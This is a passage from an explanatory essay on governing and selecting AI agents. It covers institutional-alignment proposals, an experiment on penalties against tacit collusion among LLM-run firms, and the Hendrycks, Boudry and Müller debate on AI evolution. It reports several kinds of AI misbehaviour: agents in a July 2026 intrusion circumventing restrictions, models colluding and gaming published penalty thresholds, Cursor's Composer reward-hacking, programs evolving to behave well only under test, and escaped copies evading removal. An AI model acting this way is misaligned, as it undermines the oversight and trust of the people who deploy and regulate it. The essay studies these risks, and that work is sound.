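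Törnberg therefore wants identifiable people or organisations that operate the agents to be accountable for them, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. This works only if the operator can change the agent's behaviour. To work, a penalty aimed at the agent itself must take away something the agent is trying to get. Some agents in the July 2026 intrusion risked their own runs to help others, so the threat of ending a run would probably not have stopped them.

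A penalty deters a purely self-interested agent if

*pS* ≥ *g*,

where *p* is the chance that it is imposed, *S* is its cost to the agent and *g* is the gain from breaking the rule. If the coding service catches one cheating developer in four, and cheating brings in $500, each developer has to stand to lose at least $2,000. The service could require a deposit of that size, which would also make new names expensive. Fast cycles raise the amount, because a tool that cheats for ten rounds before anyone checks has ten rounds of gains to set against the penalty.

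### What three proposals borrow

Evans and colleagues propose what they call institutional alignment. They compare the usual way of aligning a model, in which people rate its answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt it can work for billions of agents. They would rely more on lasting institutions with well-defined roles. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. They also borrow the constitutional principle that nobody should regulate themselves. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while a court's AI checks the risk assessments that another branch of government uses. People would still fill some of the roles.

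Rules that define a role, rather than who holds it, suit agents that an operator may replace at any time. But courts also consider who the judge is, and remove a judge who is related to a party. If the labour department and the company use the same model, giving it two roles doesn't produce two independent judgements. Even two different models, if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, are worth only 1.3 independent reviewers.

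Drexler takes the division of labour in large organisations as a model. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, calls the result a structured agency architecture and separates four functions:

- **Planning:** several models propose and criticise alternative plans.
- **Decision:** people choose a plan or ask for changes, with advice from other models.
- **Action:** specialised systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources.
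- **Assessment:** monitoring systems report the results, so that people can revise the plan.

Large human projects already work roughly like this. The main difference is that the planners don't need careers or ambitions, so people can discard a plan without anyone having a personal reason to defend it. Drexler limits what the acting systems may do and spend, but not how intelligent they are. He says the arrangement reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it.

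One objection is that the planners, critics and monitors could collude. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler replies that their roles put them in opposition, and that designers can train them differently and restrict their communication. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds that collusion becomes harder as the participants' knowledge and roles become more diverse. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but models can also make the same mistakes without colluding. A critic can look for flaws in a plan and still miss one because it has the same blind spot as the planner. The measurements above suggest that, among the most capable models, it is hard to find ones different enough to avoid this.

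Törnberg gives seven principles and applies them to science done by AI agents.

| Principle | What it takes from human institutions | What it changes for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Researchers who publish also review | Operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers |
| Accountable authority | Monitoring and appeals | Editors keep their authority only if their decisions hold up |
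| Separate functions | Different bodies make different kinds of judgement | Reviewers judge only whether a paper is sound, and a separate ranking decides how much attention it gets |
| Independent perspectives | Several reviewers with different expertise | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, model families, and give verdicts before seeing each other's |
| Criticism and correction | Replication and published criticism | Publication is provisional, and corrections carry over to later work that relied on the paper |
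| Human direction | Public bodies set research priorities | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | Reformers try out new rules and revise them | Researchers compare rules on matched groups of agents |

Most of the changes respond to how easily agents can produce work. Human journals can rely partly on professional norms to supply reviewers, and the effort of writing a paper limits how many they receive. Agents have no such norms and can submit papers by the thousand. Recording verdicts separately also prevents an early mistake from spreading through discussion, but it can't remove mistakes the reviewers share from training. Kohli's results suggest using different model families may not help much either.

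Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that puts five of the principles into practice. Its rules are machine-readable, and it records its decisions in a public log. Törnberg presents it as an illustration, not as evidence that the rules work.

### The same agents under different rules

Social scientists can rarely isolate the effect of an institution. If one country has independent courts and less corruption than its neighbour, the courts could be the cause, but so could the country's wealth or history, and nobody can rerun that history without the courts. With AI agents, researchers can start many groups of identical copies on the same tasks and change only the rules. Switching seven rules on or off gives 128 combinations, and running each combination 20 times takes 2,560 runs. Törnberg would measure what a group achieves separately from whether it keeps to its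 goals and limits, because a rule could improve one and harm the other.

One such experiment tested rules against collusion. Pierucci and colleagues argue that designers should look for environments in which behaving well gives agents the highest payoff, rather than for prompts that make agents behave well. They tried this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

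The experiment follows a 2024 study by Ryan Lin and colleagues, in which language models ran two firms that each made two products. Suppose the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Firm 1 makes product A for 40 per unit and B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, both products sell for about 63 and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, prices rise to 70 and each earns 1,800. The models in the 2024 study often divided the market this way, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't message each other.

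Pierucci and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion, and in the second, their prompts contained a ban. In the third, one program checked the public sales figures for signs of collusion, and another applied penalties from a published list and recorded them in an append-only log. The penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and then to temporary suspension from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by competing again. In the example, collusion adds 356 per round to a firm's profit of 1,444. The lowest fine would be 35% of the total, or 630, so it would deter the firm if it were at least 57% likely.

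GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, with either the same model on both sides or two different ones. Each of the six line-ups played 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4, according to how far firms specialised in a product and dominated it compared with ordinary competition.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Published rules and penalties |
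|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties lowered the average grade by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules and by 1.21 compared with the written ban, both large effects. All six line-ups improved, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

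The firms still broke rules often enough that the program issued 427 fines, with at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. Firms with different models colluded about as much as firms with the same one, so in this market diversity didn't give the protection that Drexler expects from it.

The grades can also miss collusion. If each firm in the example made 30 units of each product, prices would still rise to 70 and each firm would earn 1,500, which is more than under competition. Neither firm would specialise or dominate, so the grade would be 0. The program might still flag this, because another of its warning signs is output that stays too similar. The lower profits suggest that the firms competed more under the penalties, but fines account for some of the drop, so customers' prices would be a better test.

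### Will the rules keep working?

The three models were fairly small, cheap models from 2025. A stronger model might understand the penalties better and comply sooner, or it might find a way around them. The earlier team experiments give little reason to expect a steady trend as models improve. Pierucci and colleagues also chose the penalties through trials in the same kind of market, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. Collusion was unusually easy to see because there were two firms and sales figures were public. Stronger models may also recognise an experiment and behave better in it than they would in a real market.

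Agents can learn where the limits are from published rules. One condition for relief from fines was a concentration score of 0.65 or less, calculated by squaring each firm's share of a product's sales and adding the results. A firm with 77% of the sales would still qualify. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to stay just inside such limits. Törnberg expects similar problems with review credits, which agents could collect by writing superficial reviews or approving each other's papers.

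Tax authorities deal with this by publishing the law but not the list of people they will audit. The operators of an AI market could publish the rules and penalties but keep some of the checks secret. They could also change the checks more often than a legislature changes a law, if someone looks for new forms of evasion. Without secret checks, a population of copies could be harder to govern well than a population of people, because an agent that finds a loophole can share it with all the others within minutes.

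Informal practices can also develop alongside the formal rules, as when the July agents made up rules for sharing equipment and vetoing plans. Sociologists have long observed that an organisation's official procedures may have little to do with how its members work. Some informal practices are useful, and in human offices they often make up for bad rules. Törnberg therefore wants experimenters to watch for them as well as measure the effects of the official rules.

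An office's customs usually stay in that office. A practice that agents pick up from shared notes may also stay local, and clearing the notes may end it. But if the practice comes from training, as the July agents' habit of looking for partners partly did, every institution that uses the model could develop it at the same time. Institutions that were supposed to check one another would then share the practice, and might all fail to see it as a problem.

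## Who controls which AI systems multiply?

If many institutions can pick up the same bad habit from one model, it matters who decided to copy that model so widely. Speed, exact copying and reasoning affect how strongly selection acts, but they don't set its direction. In the four-tool registry, developers preferred tools that made more calls, and the average rose from 3 calls per job to 4 in one round. Suppose the company had instead approved two copies of tool A, one each of B and C, and none of D. The average would have fallen to (1 + 1 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2. The covariance in Price's equation would have been −1 instead of 1, so selection would have been just as strong in the opposite direction. Shorter cycles would then have sped up the improvement as much as they speed up the harm.

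In breeder-controlled selection, people set the criteria and decide what to copy, whereas in uncontrolled selection, whatever gets copied spreads without anyone deciding. The registry fits neither description well, because developers decide what to copy but none of them wants a service full of surplus calls.

### Competition and selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition would favour selfish and deceptive AIs even if many developers wanted the opposite. He called a system "selfish" if its behaviour spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Natural selection tends to produce such behaviour, such as cuckoos laying their eggs in other birds' nests. Hendrycks expected rivalry between companies and between countries to make natural selection a dominant influence on which AIs survive.

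Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it will usually do better and other companies will copy it. Companies are also more likely to keep an AI that is tied into their daily operations than one that is easy to switch off.

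Hendrycks saw this pressure in the history of AI. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, but they can't read a language model in the same way, and some of its abilities surprise them. Developers accepted this loss of understanding because the newer systems performed better.

Hendrycks argues in an appendix that although people choose which AIs to build, competition often forces their choice. He counts it as natural selection when a developer picks a more competitive design to keep up with rivals, and by this standard nearly all industrial AI development already works by natural selection. A developer who breeds an unselfish AI may lose customers to one who doesn't.

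### Dogs, airlines and Darwinian spaces

In 2025 the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that this argument switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, but the prediction of selfishness depends on the narrower meaning, in which nobody picks the survivors. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not breeding from the ones that bite.

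Boudry and Friederich compare different kinds of evolution using Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. Each dimension is a feature that can make a process more or less like evolution in the wild, and every evolving population has a position on each one. Some of the table's entries for AI are rough judgements.

| Dimension | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High, with occasional errors | Almost perfect for files, lower for redesigned versions |
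| Reproductive specialisation | Only some cells, such as eggs and sperm, start the next generation | No clear equivalent |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth: small changes mostly have small effects | Often rugged: one wrong line can break a program |
| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Partly its traits, partly its owner's marketing and reach |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many lineages, because developers borrow each other's ideas |
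| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate design |
| Selection | Blind | People set the criteria, at least so far |

They consider the last row the most important for predicting what AIs will be like. Even if all variation is random, a population can become tame if somebody keeps choosing the tame members to reproduce.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still fully domesticated in this sense, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. They don't equate domesticated with safe. An army could breed AIs to be as lethal as possible and still control every copy. They also agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs, which would reproduce without human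 supervision, could be a grave danger.

Competition can also favour safety. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers, regulators and courts punished failures. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a selfish variant would leave a fraction *s* more copies than its rivals in each cycle, but customers or regulators catch and reject a fraction *d* of its copies. Its numbers relative to its rivals change by a factor of (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) per cycle, so it declines if *d* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*). Catching 3% of the copies is enough to offset a 3% advantage, but if selfishness doubles the number of copies, people have to catch more than half. Airlines are a favourable case for customers and regulators because nobody can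 hide a crash. Selfish behaviour in an AI could be much easier to miss, and Boudry and Friederich accept that AI's opacity and wide range of uses make it harder to regulate than aircraft.

An AI that understood what its breeders were selecting for might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. But the first selfish tendency could have another source, such as a badly chosen reward. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned from its reward to make invalid calls that spared it a penalty. Selection would then only have to preserve the versions whose bad habits went unnoticed.

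### What training selects for

Drexler made a similar case independently, also in 2025, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. An animal that can't keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so survival shaped every animal ability. Developers select parameter settings that reduce errors on training tasks, and designs, data and procedures that yield useful models. None of these has to persist as an individual. Even failed intermediate states of a training run supply information that improves the next state, whereas an organism that dies young contributes nothing.

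Drexler therefore expects that an AI system will, by default, apply its intelligence when given a task but have no underlying drive to survive. Models can still imitate people who want to survive, because they learn from human writing. Reinforcement learning or economic pressure could also give a system lasting goals. Drexler calls this contingent agency, because it depends on conditions that developers and regulators can change.

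This account fits training better than what happens afterwards. Developers pick whole tools from a registry, and a tool that nobody uses soon loses its maintainer. Whether anyone copies a tool therefore depends largely on whether people keep using it, even though no training objective included survival.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

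Some of the evidence about ecosystems comes from simulations. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. In it, self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, with no preset definition of success. Parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Hosts evolved resistance, and cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs. These programs were far too simple to plan, so this sort of selfishness evidently doesn't require intelligence.

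Müller and colleagues considered breeder scenarios less likely to end in catastrophe and acknowledged that self-improving systems still ran mostly in closed test environments. But they thought some research, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, was moving towards an ecosystem. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

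Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary and at greater length online. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry pointed out that people chose the coding tests that decide which Darwin Gödel Machine agents reproduce. Boudry added that companies, customers and regulators were selecting AIs to be helpful and obedient, if anything too much so. Uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but Boudry saw little sign that it was close.

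*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle. It argues that if the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, regulators should act on the worst outcome in that range. It adds that an AI that deceives people gains leverage over them, which could help it reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the danger more pressing because of evidence that current AI systems can copy themselves without explicit instructions.

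Müller and colleagues also defended their earlier question about whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the COVID-19 virus descended from lineages that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled AI. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant only that people already knew the routes by which such diseases emerge and could have limited them with stricter rules.

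In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubted that anyone had known all the routes and argued that precaution can also cause deaths. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, kept countries burning fossil fuels, and the air pollution caused tens of thousands of early deaths. Boudry also compared deceptive language models with moths whose wing patterns fool predators. A moth's genes become more common if the deception works, but a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

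When a company trains a model on users' reactions, as OpenAI did before releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, an answer that pleases people by misleading them makes similar answers more likely in the next version. So at least some products have the feedback loop that Boudry finds missing, although it favors certain ways of answering rather than the survival of whole systems.

The two sides disagree less about what to do than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which is much of what Müller and colleagues want. They still disagree about how well breeders control the AIs that people already use.

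### Thousands of separate breeders

Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without a plan, produced the crops and breeds of the Middle Ages. Their differing tastes made it less likely that all dogs would end up alike.

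Rice farming is a less comforting example. For centuries farmers pulled up barnyard grass, a weed, whenever they could tell it from rice. The plants they missed set seed, and some strains now closely resemble young rice. The farmers worked separately and all wanted less of the weed, but because they used the same test, their combined weeding made it harder to spot.

The number of developers choosing which models to copy and adapt matters less than whether they select for the same traits. Some prefer chatty models and others formal ones, and these preferences partly cancel out. But whatever developers want a model for, they have to notice it and keep using it before they can adapt it. If a registry shows everyone the same usage ranking, developers with quite different purposes will all select for models that attract attention and stay in use.

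Selection also continues after a model's release. A company may choose docile models, while platforms favour those that keep people online and criminals favour those that evade filters. Boudry counts this as breeding by people with bad aims, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. Calling it breeding makes little difference to what the models will be like, but it affects the remedy. A court can fine a tobacco company, but it would struggle to find anyone responsible for barnyard grass evolving to look like rice.

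### Breeding for intelligence

Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping. Müller and colleagues argue that AI differs because developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, notes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only picks moves, so it could hardly have shown any tendency to escape. The July 2026 intrusion is a better test. OpenAI had trained its research model to persist and to work in a team, which are both useful at work. These traits also helped the agents get around their restrictions, without any of them needing a desire to dominate anyone.

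Selecting for one trait can also change another, which breeders call a correlated response. Suppose capability and skill at evading oversight have a correlation of 0.5 among candidate models. A developer who picks a model two standard deviations above average in capability will then, on average, get one that is one standard deviation above average at evasion. A model that is skilled at evasion may still not be inclined to evade, and Boudry may well be right that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to escape. Developers can also select against disobedience, and Boudry cites rising scores on alignment tests as evidence that they do. Such selection works only to the extent that the tests can detect disobedience.

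### What a breeder can't see

Müller and colleagues warn that developers will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes this, but notes that breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing anything about genes.

Breeders have had some bad surprises. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but turned out to contain high levels of a natural toxin. They withdrew it in 1970. The withdrawal worked because potatoes spread only if somebody plants them. A potato's properties also don't depend on whether anyone is testing it.

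Self-copying programs have evolved to behave differently when tested. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, Ofria's system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received them. After Ofria varied the inputs, some programs evolved to speed up only part of the time, which let them get past the test. Rainey (2023) mentions these programs in a warning that an evolving AI may not share its trainers' goals.

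Nobody rewarded those programs for deception, and they did not understand what a test was. Ofria's system produced the deception just by repeatedly deleting the variants that failed. This is an example of the gradual build-up for which Boudry and Friederich said they had seen no compelling argument, although the software was very simple. Language models can already often recognise a test. A developer who repeatedly discards models that misbehave during tests could end up with models that behave well only during tests.

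### Removing most of the copies

If AIs began to reproduce without permission, people would try to remove them. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control will select for AIs that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that feral AIs would be hard to eradicate.

Imperfect control can still succeed if it shrinks the population fast enough. Suppose there are a million escaped copies, each of which makes two new copies per cycle and then stops. One new copy in ten million can evade removal. If defenders remove 90% of the ordinary copies in every cycle, the population falls to a fifth of its size each time. About 2.5 million new copies appear before it dies out, which gives a 22% chance of at least one resistant copy. If defenders remove only 60%, about 10 million appear and the chance is 63%. If they remove less than half, the population grows and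 a resistant copy will eventually appear.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites smallpox, the only human disease that people have eradicated. They did it without vaccinating everyone, but the virus couldn't reason about the campaign. If one escaped AI in 10,000 could work out how to avoid removal, defenders who removed 90% of the copies would face about 250 resistant ones.

Boudry expects a long arms race without a permanent winner, as with computer viruses, and thinks people will need obedient AIs to hunt the feral ones. But *The Selfish Machine?* itself points out that most computer viruses have no source of variation, so decades of experience with them are a poor guide to software that evolves. Boudry also observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is partly because they need their hosts, whereas Hendrycks expects that AIs will eventually not need people.

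A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs start with the traits breeders gave them, so they remain much tamer than wolves. An escaped AI would probably start out tame too. How long it stayed tame would depend on its cycle time, since a trait with a small advantage takes hundreds of cycles to spread.

### Harm from a breeder in full control

People who fully control which AI systems are copied can still harm users by selecting for the wrong trait. Drexler worries mainly about AIs that become too good at pleasing people. Social media companies selected programs for their ability to hold users' attention. The programs worked as intended, and Drexler blames them for addiction and polarisation.

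Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion chatbot. Users spend 60 minutes a day with one version and 40 with the other. Those with the 40-minute version see their friends more often, and a year later more of them are glad they signed up. The company judges the versions by minutes of use, so it copies the 60-minute one. This happens without anyone losing control, and every user chose to keep talking.

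Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its intoxicating ingredient. Boudry finds such language misleading, like saying that poodles' genes manipulated people into liking fluffy dogs, and would rather blame the people who profit. He seems right about responsibility, but this offers little reassurance if the breeder is the one who profits. In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks remarks that a tamed AI would serve humanity, or at least the machine's owner.

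Shutting down unauthorised copies wouldn't help here. The company would have to judge its versions by slower outcomes, such as what users say after a year. Regulators might have to require this, because a rival that kept judging versions by minutes of use would win more of people's time. Selecting versions that users like can also weaken the company's control over time. Hendrycks expected people to defend AIs they had become attached to, as many GPT-4o users later did.

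### Signs that control is weakening

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. They propose that developers check each system for five properties that together would let it evolve. The table applies this check to the coding service and adds signs that people are losing control.

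| Property | In the coding service | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| It can create new instances | A planner starts copies of itself for large jobs | Copies keep running after the job, or run on computers nobody approved |
| Changes persist and pass on | Notes, prompts and tool files | Old instructions reappear after engineers have cleared them |
| It has a source of variation | Developers and language models rewrite tools | More versions have no recorded author or parent |
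| Something selects among versions | The usage ranking | Tools spread although they do worse by the company's own criteria |
| It can act on its surroundings | Access to customers' code and the internet | Components obtain accounts, money or computing power without approval |

Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, helper agents, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run, with no release review between versions. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for all these parts, and would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a signature that its operator could revoke, and developers would have to pass shutdown tests set in advance.

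These are mostly yes-or-no rules. They don't specify how much variation or selection is too much, and an ordinary product like the coding service already has all five properties. A regulator would also need numbers that change as control weakens.

Epidemiologists measure how many new cases each case causes, and a similar measure would suit escaped software. It would be the average number of unauthorised copies that each unauthorised copy makes before somebody removes it. At 0.8, ten escaped copies lead to about 50 in total before the outbreak ends. At 0.98 they lead to about 500, and above 1 the outbreak can keep growing. Investigators would have to estimate this number from the copies they find, so their estimate would be too low if the copies they miss are the ones that spread best.

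That number would stay at zero in a company where people approve every copy without influencing what spreads. The coding service could check for this by measuring the correlation between how often developers copy each tool and how well it does what the company wants, such as making repairs that last. If that correlation fell from 0.6 to zero over a year while the correlation between copying and calls per job rose, the usage ranking would be determining which tools multiply, even though the company still approved each one.
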